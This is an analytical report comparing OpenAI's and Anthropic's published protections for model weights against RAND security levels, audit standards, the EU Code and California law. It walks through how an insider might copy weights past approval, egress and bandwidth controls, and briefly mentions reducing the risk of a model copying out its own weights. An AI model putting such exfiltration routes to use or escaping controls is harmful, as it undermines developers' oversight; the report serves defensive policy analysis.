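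The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed 1,000 people and on how easily each of them could take a copy. Dean guessed that the companies probably guarded against copying with measures such as confidential computing, a hardware feature that keeps data encrypted while a chip works on it. He did not discuss the approval and network rules that OpenAI had described ten months earlier.

Dean also changed the scale slightly. He counts a company as reaching a level if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing the weights in under two months. This requires a higher probability than RAND's "can likely thwart" but covers a shorter period, because RAND gives an OC3 attacker several months. His level 2 is similar to Stein-Perlman's SL2 but not identical.

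### Estimates for the industry in general

Other judgments about weak security concern leading developers as a group. They are relevant to OpenAI only if it is typical of them.

Dean based some of his forecasts on anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. In one poll, there was a strong consensus that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. The respondents know the field, but their forecast concerns state attackers, who could still steal a model from a company well above level 2.

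Dean also estimated how many insiders might be working for someone else. He started from a rate of 0.5 percent, or five in 1,000, among staff with privileged access at the leading American company. That was roughly the share he thought were spies among the Manhattan Project's most important employees. He was even more pessimistic about algorithmic secrets, which he thought might be stolen in a fairly amateur attempt, such as paying an office cleaner $5,000.

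In his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, one of two part-time members of Anthropic's first security team, argued that developers in general were falling behind. He did not assign OpenAI a security level. He said Anthropic's security team had since grown to a few dozen people, so the companies he was criticizing were changing quickly. In a report on whether the US government should push private developers to improve their security, RAND pointed to competitive pressure and inconsistent approaches despite some voluntary commitments.

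Analysts widely agree that no frontier developer is at SL5. That does not show that OpenAI is at SL2, which is a much stronger claim. Falling short of SL5 means that a developer's security would fail against a superpower, whereas SL2 security would fail even against a criminal gang.

The estimates that name OpenAI are also old. Dean's is for December 2024, and Stein-Perlman's dates from 2025. Dean expected the leading American companies to reach level 3 during 2026, mainly by restricting high-bandwidth connections out of their data centers. The offline training environments that OpenAI described in October 2026 are a step toward that. No analyst appears to have published a new estimate of OpenAI's level since then.

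### What OpenAI has answered

OpenAI appears not to have replied publicly to either estimate. Its contributions to the outside assessments are its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, which had no security section, and the one sentence in Stanford's index.

OpenAI has come closest to a counterclaim in saying that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Stein-Perlman took this to mean that OpenAI thought it was meeting its own standard for High models, though he noted that it had not said so explicitly. Even if that reading is correct, the claim doesn't contradict his guess that OpenAI's security is slightly above SL2, because OpenAI has never specified which attackers its standard is meant to stop.

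OpenAI is not entirely to blame for the lack of an answer. Stein-Perlman wrote on AI Lab Watch that security is so opaque that a company can't easily demonstrate its security level, even if it wants to. He thought this also discourages developers from spending more on security, because each has reason to suspect that its competitors are cutting corners and has no way to check.

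## Whether OpenAI has placed itself on any external scale

OpenAI appears never to have publicly claimed a RAND security level. It claims to meet several general security standards, and it wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the EU that cover model weights. Auditors and regulators can check some of these claims, which makes them stronger evidence than OpenAI's own statements. But a company can meet all of these standards and legal requirements without showing which attackers it could stop.

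OpenAI also grades its models' capabilities on scales that are easy to mistake for security levels. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra met the Critical threshold, it was grading the model's ability to hack. The Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI defined the tiers by what a model can do and attached no security requirement to any of them. In its 2025 paper on data centers abroad, OpenAI wrote that its security measures "scale with the capabilities of our models", but it did not specify a level.

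### What an ISO 27001 certificate covers

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company decides which parts of its business to include, lists the risks to them, chooses controls and keeps records of how well they work. It must also compare its choices with a reference list of 93 controls and justify any it leaves out. An accredited firm then reviews documents, interviews staff and samples records. The certificate lasts three years, with smaller audits in between.

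If OpenAI decided that theft by a researcher was a serious risk and adopted multi-party approval in response, the auditor would check that the risk assessment exists, that managers signed off on the rule and that staff follow it. If OpenAI instead decided that one manager's approval was enough, the auditor could pass that too, as long as the company had documented its reasoning and kept to the rule.

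The certificate's scope matters just as much, because a company can certify the service it sells to businesses and leave out its research computers. OpenAI describes its security program as protecting model weights, training data and customer data, but does not specify in the framework whether the certificate covers the whole program.

OpenAI also cites three related standards: ISO 27017 for cloud services, ISO 27018 for personal data in public clouds, and ISO 27701 for privacy management. The last two matter to customers whose data OpenAI holds, but readers can learn very little from them about who can copy a model.

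### What a SOC 2 auditor tests

SOC 2 is a report that an accounting firm writes about a company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its data processing. In a Type I report, the auditor judges the design of the controls on a particular date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

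OpenAI says it has had Type II audits, which are the more useful kind for a question about insiders because they can expose a rule that staff ignore. If multi-party approval is among the controls, the auditor might pick 25 access requests from the past six months and check each for a second approval. If one had only a single approval, the auditor would list it as an exception in the report, where a customer could see it.

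But the company writes the description of its own system and chooses the controls it believes meet the criteria. If it has no control to stop an approved researcher from copying the weights to a private server, the auditor might not test for that. OpenAI did not specify in its framework which systems the audits covered or over what period.

### NIST SP 800-53 and FedRAMP

NIST SP 800-53 is the US standards agency's catalog of more than a thousand security controls and refinements, written mainly for federal agencies. NIST does not certify companies against it. An agency chooses one of three baselines (low, moderate or high), and its assessors examine documents, interview staff and test the controls.

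The catalog includes measures that would help against insiders, such as a dedicated insider threat program and dual authorization (multi-party approval). But none of the three baselines includes dual authorization, so a company could follow even the high baseline and let one person approve access to its weights.

FedRAMP is the US government's program for clearing cloud services for federal use. An independent assessor tests the service against controls drawn mainly from SP 800-53 and runs a penetration test. Once authorized, the provider must keep reporting on the service's security. An authorization covers only a particular service within a defined boundary, which could include the version of a chatbot that an agency uses but not the machines that train the next model.

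### Why these audits don't name an attacker

Under ISO 27001, each company decides which threats matter to it. A SOC 2 auditor judges controls against general criteria that apply equally to a payroll provider and an AI developer. NIST's baselines have levels, but they depend on how much damage the loss of a system would do. A high baseline shows that the system is important, but it is much weaker evidence that the system would keep out a criminal gang with $1 million.

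Auditors can grade security by the kind of attacker it is meant to stop. IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems such as those in power plants, has four security levels based on an attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation. The top level of the US defense certification program that RAND borrowed from adds requirements for defending against advanced persistent threats, well-resourced groups that can stay inside a network for months. OpenAI cites neither in the security sections of its two frameworks.

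The general audits still have some value, because many thefts start with an unpatched server or a former employee's forgotten account, and auditors are good at finding those. But the audits don't help much in telling RAND's levels apart, because thousands of ordinary companies hold the same certificates and very few of them could stop a determined insider.

### The difference between "aligned" and "certified"

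OpenAI uses several verbs to describe how its practices relate to these standards. In 2025, it wrote that its practices "align with" four of them. The 2026 wording is more precise and shows that only some of the claims depend on an outside auditor.

| Standard | Security appendix, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 | "align with" | "aligned with", and a certification | Read the certificate and its scope |
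| ISO 27017, 27018 and 27701 | Not mentioned | "aligned with" | Ask whether an auditor has assessed them |
| SOC 2 | "align with" | Type II audits | Read the auditor's report |
| NIST SP 800-53 | "align with" | Not mentioned | No certificate exists |
| FedRAMP | "align with" | Not mentioned | Look for an authorization in the government's public list |
| ISO 42001 and NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Not mentioned | "informed by" | Nothing specific to check |

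A company that has organized its work along the lines of a standard can say that it aligns with that standard without outside confirmation. Certification requires an auditor to sign a judgment. The ISO 27001 certificate and the SOC 2 reports are therefore OpenAI's strongest external evidence, despite their limits.

OpenAI dropped SP 800-53 and FedRAMP from the 2026 document, but it may still follow them. It may have kept the list short for regulators, who care more about international standards. The 2025 wording also does not show that OpenAI had a FedRAMP authorization at the time, because "align with" would have been an odd way to describe one.

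### Standards written for AI

In April 2025, OpenAI said two AI-specific efforts "may" help: work by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, and NIST's AI additions to SP 800-218, its guide to secure software development.

NIST had already published its supplement for generative AI in July 2024. It recommends extra protection for model weights in proportion to the risk, such as multi-party authorization. The supplement addresses weight security much more directly than ISO 27001 does, but it only makes recommendations and has no levels or certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance released a catalog of controls for AI in July 2025.

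OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mentions neither Anthropic's ASL-3 standard nor RAND's security levels. It cites ISO 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as informing OpenAI's approach to safety risks. ISO 42001 is a standard for managing AI responsibly across an organization. Auditors can certify companies against it, but OpenAI does not claim certification in the document. The NIST framework is voluntary guidance, and neither it nor ISO 42001 sets rules for who can open a weight file.

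OpenAI may use the security standards internally without announcing it. But its public policies don't indicate that it adopted either standard as its measure for protecting weights, and the word "may" never committed it to do so.

### How the EU Code dropped its RAND minimum

The EU Code of Practice nearly put every signatory on RAND's scale. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that need a framework under the Code, shows what changed, because METR revised it as the Code developed.

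METR based the April 2025 version of its template on the Code's third draft. The template's imaginary developer promised to "Meet at least the RAND SL3 security goal", which METR described as protection against well-resourced and motivated adversaries other than states. The developer also promised to protect against human and AI insiders, and to aim for at least SL4 once it could reasonably foresee attacks by OC4 groups. Under these commitments, the template listed ISO 27001, SP 800-53 and SOC 2 as standards for everyday practices that would help the developer reach SL3. METR therefore treated the standards that OpenAI cites as part of the route to SL3, not as a substitute for it.

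The final Code, published on July 10, 2025, has no such minimum. Each company must instead define a security goal that specifies the attackers its measures are meant to stop, "including non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The goal must account for its models' current and expected capabilities.

METR's August template still used RAND's levels, but as suggestions. It listed SL3 and SL4 as examples of industry best practice. It also kept SL3 in its sample risk tiers, for instance as the security to have in place before developing a model that could help non-experts make biological weapons. For a model that could speed up AI research, METR lowered the level it asked for from "SL4+" in April to SL3 "or higher" in August. It noted that the Code does not prescribe any of these tiers.

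The third draft of the Code would have committed every signatory to an SL3 target. The final text only commits each company to choosing a target, so two signatories can plan for quite different attackers. Both must still include insiders and outside criminals, which makes the Code stricter than ISO 27001 on this point.

The Code also sets objectives that are more specific than most of what OpenAI has published. As METR's template presents them, a developer should:

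- keep track of every copy of the weights, on every device and in every location
- prevent unauthorized copying to devices that it does not manage
- protect the weights while they are stored, moved and used
- reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights out
- bring in independent experts to validate its security if its own staff lack the expertise that the goal requires

These duties don't cover a model that is weaker than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because stealing it would gain a thief little. Older models therefore stop being covered as openly available ones overtake them.

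### What OpenAI's public summary leaves out

OpenAI describes the Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of its fuller Safety and Security Framework under the EU Code. The summary's headings on unreleased weights, interfaces, insider threats and security assurance closely follow those in the Code.

The summary leaves out the security goal. OpenAI introduced its list of measures as a way to meet "the goals described above", but those goals are only to protect its assets from unauthorized access and preserve their confidentiality, integrity and availability. Almost any company could adopt them. OpenAI gave insiders a separate heading but did not name any class of outside attacker or specify which insiders it expects to stop.

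The full framework may well name the attackers OpenAI has in mind. The Code requires companies to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office but lets them leave sensitive material out of the public version. If OpenAI has complied, regulators have this information even though the public doesn't. That would still be a form of accountability, because an official could compare the goal with the measures and ask why a particular attacker is missing.

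It is less clear why the goal would need to stay secret, since Anthropic published a detailed list of attackers in 2025.

The Code helps clarify whether "unreleased" weights in OpenAI's summary include those of models OpenAI has launched. By METR's account, the Code requires developers to protect weights until they securely delete or openly release them. If OpenAI uses "unreleased" in that sense, its promise also covers models that customers can use through a chatbot but cannot download.

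The Code may be awkward for Anthropic too, because it requires every security goal to include insider threats and Anthropic's ASL-3 standard left out sophisticated insiders. Anthropic could argue that covering basic insiders is enough for its current models, since the Code does not specify how capable the insiders must be. That argument is weak, though, because it would exclude nearly everyone able to open the weights.

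### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies to the same document. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company, and how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". METR quoted the clause on standards when it revised its template in November 2025 to cover the new law.

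The Act does not set a minimum level of security or mention RAND, so a developer could comply by accurately describing fairly weak protections. The law works mainly by enforcing what companies publish. If a developer breaks its published framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That makes vague wording safer for the company. If OpenAI promised SL3 and a court later found that it had fallen far short, it could face a large penalty. If it promises access controls, "e.g." multi-party approval, a violation is much harder to prove.

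The Act's reporting rules count the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a spy who copied a model and used it quietly might never trigger a report.

OpenAI has proposed broader requirements at the federal level. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a policy paper it published in June 2026, proposes that companies report unauthorized access to sensitive model weights, even if no injury results. It also proposes that they "implement cybersecurity and insider-threat protections to secure unreleased model weights". OpenAI again did not specify a security level or which attackers these protections should stop.

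Two ideas in the same paper would make a real external measure possible. An independent auditor would check each large developer every year against common standards, and assessors certified by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, would periodically examine matters including the security of frontier models. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argued that "stronger safety and cybersecurity standards are needed across the industry". Such standards could grade resistance to particular attackers if governments wrote them that way. OpenAI deserves credit for supporting outside assessment in principle, but it could name the attackers it already plans for without a new law.

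### Whether either company has claimed a RAND level

OpenAI gives no RAND level in the security appendix of its Preparedness Framework, anywhere in the Frontier Governance Framework, or in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, its April 2026 plan for cyber defense.

In that plan, OpenAI wrote that it was "continuing to raise the security baseline" with tighter access controls and stronger separation of sensitive systems, but it did not say how high the baseline was. It argued that companies must take compromised insiders as seriously as outside intrusion, and it listed improvements to need-to-know access, the detection of unusual behavior and the records used to investigate incidents. It also reported that leading organizations were independently stress-testing its security, but it gave no standard for passing.

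The closest OpenAI has come to claiming a security level was in May 2024, when it said it aimed to eventually withstand sophisticated state attackers. OpenAI may have given a level in a confidential filing, a contract or a little-noticed remark by an executive. But critics have asked it for this information, so it would have good reason to publicize a flattering answer.

Any claim by OpenAI to meet a RAND level would be its own opinion, but the claim could still be useful. Google DeepMind uses RAND levels in its framework, which gives outsiders a target to hold the company to. A company could also state a level along with its reasons and known weaknesses.

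Anthropic uses RAND's terms in its recommendations for the industry but appears not to have claimed a level either. It has been more open than OpenAI about what it cannot promise. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that Anthropic's August risk report described two groups as "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, was secure enough against them.

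This nearly amounts to a statement that Anthropic does not claim SL3, which is supposed to stop insiders with access. A company that leaves such insiders out of scope is promising less than SL3, even if its controls would stop some of them. OpenAI's documents don't support the same inference, because OpenAI hasn't specified which insiders its security claims cover.

Others have placed both companies on RAND's scale. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal, two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gave the same range, but Mehta (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that the assessments placed both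 below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the two companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

These placements are more recent, and perhaps slightly higher, than the 2025 estimates of roughly SL2. They depend mostly on unnamed people, and Reuters could not independently verify the report. The accounts also don't specify what "just below" SL3 means. A company at that level might stop most criminal gangs but fail to stop its own researchers, or the reverse.

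Anthropic disputed the newspaper's account of the assessments, saying that RAND had done them without access to the company's internal systems. That is a reasonable objection, but Anthropic did not give its own grade in the reported reply. Faisal's account includes no response from OpenAI to the placement.

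## How specific the two companies' claims are, control by control

Neither company claims a RAND level, so outsiders have to rely on what each has published about individual controls. Some of these statements are specific enough to disprove, but others would be true of almost any large technology company.

### A test with four questions

Four questions help to tell a specific claim from a vague one:

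1. Does the company name the control?
2. Does it describe the control as done, as required, or only as something it "may" do?
3. Does it specify which weights and which people the control covers?
4. Does it give a number or fact that an outsider could check?

If a company wrote only that it protects its models with access controls, it would name a control but leave the other questions unanswered. It would answer all four questions well if it wrote that every employee needs a second person's approval to open any model's weights, and that the approval expires after 24 hours.

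A claim counts as checkable if an outsider with an employee's login, or an auditor with a day on site, could show it to be false. Both companies say that permissions expire, for example, but neither says after how long. A permission that lasted a year would fit their wording, so an auditor could not fault either company for how long its permissions last.

The test is this report's own, not RAND's or any auditor's, and someone else could reasonably mark a few of the answers differently. It grades the wording of the claims, not how well the companies are protected. A control that a company doesn't mention may still be in place. For example, Anthropic's ASL-3 report does not mention automatic screen locking on laptops, which RAND lists at SL1, but that is no reason to conclude that Anthropic's laptops stay unlocked.

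The answers for OpenAI come mainly from its June 2024 post on research systems, the 2025 Preparedness Framework and the 2026 Frontier Governance Framework. Where OpenAI's wording changed, the comparison uses the firmest version. The answers for Anthropic come from its May 2025 ASL-3 report, which is its fullest account and reprints the security standard. Anthropic's current policy no longer contains that standard, but the company promises protections at least as strong.

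| Control | Company | Named? | Status | Which weights and people | Checkable detail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers in scope | OpenAI | Partly | Required (2025) | High models; internal and external adversaries | No |
| | Anthropic | Yes | Required (2025) | ASL-3 models; groups in and out of scope | Yes: a list that readers can apply to most thieves |
| Approval for weight access | OpenAI | Yes | Done (2024); only an example (2026) | Weights in research storage; anyone who asks | Yes: nobody gets access alone |
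| | Anthropic | Yes | Done (2025) | Model weights; any employee | Yes: a second person, a physical key and a justification |
| Time limits | OpenAI | Yes | Done (2024) | Sensitive resources, including weights | No |
| | Anthropic | Yes | Done (2025) | Model weights; any employee | No |
| Number of people with access | OpenAI | Partly | Required (2025) | All models, High ones especially | No |
| | Anthropic | Partly | Expected (2025) | Sensitive assets | No |
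| Logging | OpenAI | Yes | Required (2025); "may" for some records (2026) | Staff access | No |
| | Anthropic | Yes | Done (2025) | Security events | No |
| Egress | OpenAI | Yes | Done (2024) | Research environment | Yes: only listed destinations work |
| | Anthropic | Yes | Done, but "preliminary" (2025) | Environments that hold weights | No |
| Encryption | OpenAI | Yes | Done (2026) | Unreleased weights, in storage and in transit | Yes: one unencrypted copy would disprove it |
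| | Anthropic | Yes | Done (2025) | Not specified | No |
| Screening and monitoring of insiders | OpenAI | Yes | Done (2026) | Employees and contractors | No |
| | Anthropic | Partly | Done (2025) | Not specified | No |
| Security staffing | OpenAI | Partly | Done (2026) | Whole company | Partly: cover at all hours, but no headcount |
| | Anthropic | Yes | Done (2025) | Whole company | Yes: 5.2 percent of employees |
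| Audits | OpenAI | Yes | Done (2026) | Not specified | Yes: ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II |
| | Anthropic | Yes | Done (2025) | Not specified | Yes: the same two, ISO 42001 and CSA STAR Level 2 |
| Partner-hosted copies | OpenAI | Partly | Promised (2025) | Every person and organization | No |
| | Anthropic | Yes | Required (2025) | Partners that host models | Yes: nine controls that a partner must have |

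### Where neither company gives outsiders anything to check

Anthropic gives a checkable detail for five of the 11 controls and OpenAI for four, with a partial answer on staffing. That difference is too small to rank the companies. The four controls for which neither company gives a detail are more informative: time limits, the number of people with access, logging, and staff screening and monitoring. Those controls matter most against an employee who has already passed login and approval.

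OpenAI requires access to be "strictly limited", and Anthropic expected its measures to include "weight access minimization". Either phrase could describe access for 50 people or 5,000, so outsiders have had to guess the number. Dean assumed 1,000 people for his forecast, and Habryka thought Anthropic's exclusion for insiders might cover anywhere from 50 to 3,000 people, depending on how one reads it.

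A log is only useful if the person it records can't change it and somebody reads it. RAND's SL2 benchmark therefore includes logs that people can add to but not edit. Anthropic says it analyzes its security logs automatically, which partly meets the need for somebody to read them. OpenAI required logging and review in 2025. Neither company says whether staff can alter the logs or how long it keeps them.

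Screening is the only one of the four controls where OpenAI's claims are clearly more specific than Anthropic's. OpenAI says it screens and trains employees and contractors, and watches for unusual activity. It does not say how often it screens them, or whether it screens researchers with access to weights more closely than other staff. The ASL-3 report does not mention screening, but Anthropic's older ASL-2 standard, which the newer measures build on, calls for an insider risk program that ties access to job roles.

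### Where OpenAI is more specific

OpenAI describes its technical systems in more detail than Anthropic does. In 2024 OpenAI named Azure, Entra ID, Kubernetes, gVisor and its own AccessManager. It also wrote that it keeps passwords and other credentials in key management services, and that software checks its infrastructure against the expected settings at every change, usually several times a day. RAND lists something similar at SL3, where code should enforce security policies so that the company doesn't rely on people following instructions.

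Product names let an expert ask precise questions. Someone who knows Kubernetes could ask which jobs OpenAI allows to run with extra privileges, since those jobs are the most likely to break out of their containers. Anthropic lists many of the same kinds of control, such as network segmentation and hardened storage, but deliberately describes them only in general terms. It says it did so because space was limited and security professionals already know these approaches.

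The weakness of OpenAI's description is its age. OpenAI called it a snapshot and has rebuilt much of its research environment since the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI's most specific statements concern the monitoring it described in August 2026. It named the method, specified which models and activities the monitoring covers, and gave figures for alert times and computing costs. These statements would pass all four questions, although the 30-minute alert time is a target, not a guarantee. But the figures are for monitoring models, and OpenAI has published none for how quickly it would notice an employee copying a checkpoint.

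OpenAI has also named some of the outsiders who test its security, so other people know whom to ask about the testing. Anthropic's report refers only to "world-class penetration testers". OpenAI named SpecterOps in 2025 and added Cathedral in *Preparing our next security sprint to harden OpenAI* (2026). Cathedral is a security firm whose researchers will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's defenses. OpenAI described the targets broadly, as its systems and platforms.

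### Where Anthropic is more specific

Anthropic is better at describing what its controls should achieve. The clearest example is its list of attackers, which a reader can usually use to work out whether Anthropic promises protection against a particular thief. OpenAI's "internal or external" actors include everyone, so a reader can't tell from the phrase which ones OpenAI expects to stop.

Anthropic also published the six routes it considered:

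- breaking into employees' laptops and phones
- tampering with software or services that it buys
- physical attacks
- attacks on its cloud systems
- expanding legitimate but limited access until it reaches the weights
- moving the data out

A basic insider would have to expand their limited access. Anthropic included coercing employees to help among physical attacks. The standard, however, excludes anyone who can request access to the systems that process weights, coerced or not. The two are consistent only if the coerced employee cannot get such access, as with an office manager who lets a stranger into the building.

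The ASL-3 standard has four criteria for what Anthropic must show before it can call its security sufficient. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists practices for High models but includes no comparable test of whether those practices are sufficient.

RAND's SL3 benchmark is a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company, whichever is larger. Anthropic's staffing figure of 5.2 percent just clears that, but it includes "security-adjacent" roles, so the team in RAND's sense may be smaller. The SL4 benchmark is about 100 people, which at 5.2 percent would require a company of about 1,900 employees.

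Anthropic requires nine kinds of control for partners, including protection against the partner's own insiders. OpenAI promised only that nobody would gain access without its direct approval, and one approval could cover a whole partner company. But Anthropic's list is weaker than RAND's in at least one respect. It requires only "logical separation", meaning that software keeps one customer's data apart from another's, possibly on the same machine. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires machines that no other organization uses.

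### RAND's measures at SL3 and SL4

RAND gives much more detail than either company. The benchmark for each of its security levels includes all the measures from the levels below. The table lists the main measures that protect weights and guard against insiders. "Yes" means the company describes the measure as in place or required, and "partly" means it describes something weaker or less definite. "No" means only that the measure doesn't appear in the company's documents listed above or, for OpenAI, in its 2026 posts on Astra and training security. Plans and proposals don't count.

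| Level | RAND's measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Keep weights in a few central places where staff can't make extra copies | No | Partly |
| SL3 | Use machines that no other organization shares | No | Partly |
| SL3 | Give nobody direct read access, even authorized users | Partly | No |
| SL3 | Cap the output, or isolate the network, for people who run their own code on weights | Partly | Partly |
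| SL3 | Allow at most 100 people capped access, 50 isolated access and 20 the ability to copy | No | No |
| SL3 | Give nobody permanent access | Yes | Yes |
| SL3 | Have two people approve changes to sensitive code | Yes | Partly |
| SL3 | Have security staff review sensitive actions before they go ahead | No | No |
| SL3 | Require several approvers, including a senior executive, for each full copy | No | No |
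| SL3 | Combine manual spot checks with automated alerts on people's use of weights | Partly | Partly |
| SL3 | Check everyone's background, and screen people with access every six months | Partly | No |
| SL3 | Hire elite testers and give them an employee's login | Partly | Partly |
| SL3 | Plant decoys, such as fake weights | No | Yes |
| SL3 | Have a security team of 24 people or 5 percent of staff, whichever is larger | No | Yes |
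| SL3 | Build two layers of defense, each of which holds if the other fails | Partly | Partly |
| SL4 | Use hardware to cap all data leaving the place that stores the weights | No | No |
| SL4 | Keep weights encrypted even while a chip uses them | No | No |
| SL4 | Separate the storage physically from the outside world | Partly | No |
| SL4 | Vet people with direct access as the US vets its nuclear weapons staff | No | No |
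| SL4 | Test employees' integrity occasionally | No | No |
| SL4 | Wait at least 24 hours before changing the code that controls access to weights | No | No |
| SL4 | Protect the logs in hardware | No | No |
| SL4 | Keep trying to smuggle weights out from the inside | Partly | No |
| SL4 | Have about 100 security staff | No | No |

Of the 15 measures at SL3, OpenAI clearly describes two and Anthropic three. OpenAI describes something weaker for six more, and Anthropic for seven more. A "no" is not a failure, because RAND expects companies to reach the same goal in different ways, and some of the measures are contentious. For example, many of RAND's own experts thought decoys ineffective, so the decoys Anthropic describes may not add much security.

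The two companies and RAND also differ on when a second person should be involved. OpenAI and Anthropic both emphasize approval when somebody requests access. RAND's list calls for two people to be involved in changes to sensitive code, and for security staff to review any sensitive action before it goes ahead. A security officer is harder to persuade than a friendly colleague, and reviewing each action could catch misuse by someone with valid access.

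Both companies' network controls are the closest they come to an independent second layer of defense. OpenAI says that breaking into one job should not be enough to reach the internet. Anthropic expects its bandwidth cap to make theft very difficult "over time", even if an attacker has otherwise badly compromised its systems. RAND recommends testing each layer on the assumption that all the others have failed, and neither company says it does this.

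The companies make almost no specific claims about SL4 controls, since neither claims to have reached that level. OpenAI gets its two partial marks for the offline training environments it described in late 2026 and for using its own models to look for ways out of them. Some of the other controls are in the companies' plans. OpenAI proposed encrypted hardware in 2024, and Anthropic has built prototypes of isolated environments.

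### An employee who already has access

Suppose a researcher with valid permission for a model with one terabyte of weights decides to take a copy. The researcher works alone and has no outside money or help. RAND puts this person in OC3, so SL3 should stop them.

At OpenAI, the approval rule no longer helps, because the approvers have already agreed. Nothing in the 2024 post forbids the researcher from copying the files to another machine inside the research environment. Sending them to a private server should fail, since OpenAI blocks every destination not on its list. The researcher could look for a listed destination that accepts uploads, or for a route the post doesn't cover, such as a storage device. OpenAI's undisclosed detection systems might catch either attempt. For Astra, the isolation OpenAI added in August 2026 would probably close more routes.

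If an OpenAI researcher stole model weights despite the company's controls, it would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken a promise. The company has said which controls it uses, but not that they will stop its own researchers.

At Anthropic, a second person has also already approved the researcher's access. The researcher has to finish before the permission expires, and either stay under the bandwidth cap or move slowly enough not to trigger an alert. Anthropic has published neither the time limit nor the cap, so outsiders can't tell how hard this is. The decoys won't help much, since the researcher knows where the real files are.

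Anthropic's standard does settle responsibility. ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders such as the researcher, so the theft would not count as a failure to meet the standard, even though several of Anthropic's controls make it harder.

Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, the researcher would never have had the files. RAND rules out direct read access even for authorized users, because anyone who can read the weights can easily copy them. It suggests three ways to work without it:

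- **Vetted functions.** The researcher can send the model text and get an answer, or run particular training steps, through code that the security team has checked. The check has to be thorough. A function that returns one weight at a time looks harmless, but a program can call it until it has all of them.
- **Capped output.** The researcher can run any code on a server that lets very little data out. RAND's example is 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, even a copy compressed to a tenth of its size would take about 28 years.
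- **An isolated network.** The researcher can do anything with the weights, but on computers with no outside connection, in a room where security staff keep storage devices from going in or out.

RAND's numbers for capped output are inconsistent. It suggests keeping the total below about 1 percent of the weights a year, which is 10 gigabytes for this model, but also suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each of perhaps 50 accounts, or 600 gigabytes a year. Together, the accounts could take out a compressed copy in two months. That hardly matters for a researcher acting alone, but it would matter if a hacker took over many accounts at once.

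These restrictions also make research harder. RAND acknowledged that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings needs full access to the weights, so it is incompatible with all three options. That may be one reason neither company has promised to end direct access. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that exceptions are sometimes vital for research, and Anthropic's use of two-party control implies that some employees will need to reach the weights.

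The theft is harder to stop if a foreign intelligence service has recruited the researcher, which makes it an OC4 operation or worse. SL3 limits output through only some of the routes to the weights, while SL4 uses hardware to limit it on every connection, for example to 5 percent of the weights' size per year. Even that limit would let out a compressed copy in two years, and RAND says the right figure needs more research. SL4 therefore also relies on vetting the researcher and, if possible, on help from counterintelligence agencies. Anthropic's standard also explicitly excludes theft by a recruited researcher. OpenAI has not said whether it expects to stop it.

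## Whether published detail shows how secure a company is

A vague security policy is only weak evidence of poor security. A company with poor security will probably publish one because it has little to describe. But a company with good security may also publish one, because its lawyers want to avoid promises that a regulator could enforce or because its security team doesn't want to help attackers.

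A made-up example shows roughly how weak published detail is as evidence of a company's security. Suppose half of AI developers guard their weights well and half badly, and that 60 percent of the good ones and 80 percent of the bad ones publish vague policies, while the rest publish detailed ones. A vague policy would then raise the chance that a developer has poor security from 50 percent to about 57 percent, and a detailed policy would raise the chance of good security from 50 percent to about 67 percent.

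A published security claim is stronger evidence when a badly guarded company could not easily publish the same words. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that where nobody checks, careless developers can make similar claims to careful ones at lower cost. Any company can write that it follows least privilege. Falsely announcing that a named firm spent a month with a researcher's login and failed to take the model weights is riskier, because the firm could contradict it.

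### Whether secrecy protects the weights

The usual argument for publishing little about security is that attackers read policies too. Brundage and colleagues accept this in part, since they think many security details are "legitimately confidential" and that developers may publish less about some safeguards as criminals and states misuse AI more. But secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's claims. When Habryka accused Anthropic in 2025 of breaking its policy, the company's deputy security chief could not discuss particular cloud partners, so outsiders had no way to settle the question.

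An old counterargument in security engineering comes from the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns its design, as long as the key stays secret. By that reasoning, a company's security system is badly designed if its weights are safe only while nobody knows its approval rules.

Secrecy protects even less against insiders. OpenAI's researchers know how its access system works because they use it. Leaving the rules out of a public policy hides them from outsiders, but almost everyone who can already access the weights knows them.

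Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require a company to publish everything, though. An alarm threshold is more like a key than a design, since it stops working once the thief knows it. The two sides disagree less if they consider each kind of information separately:

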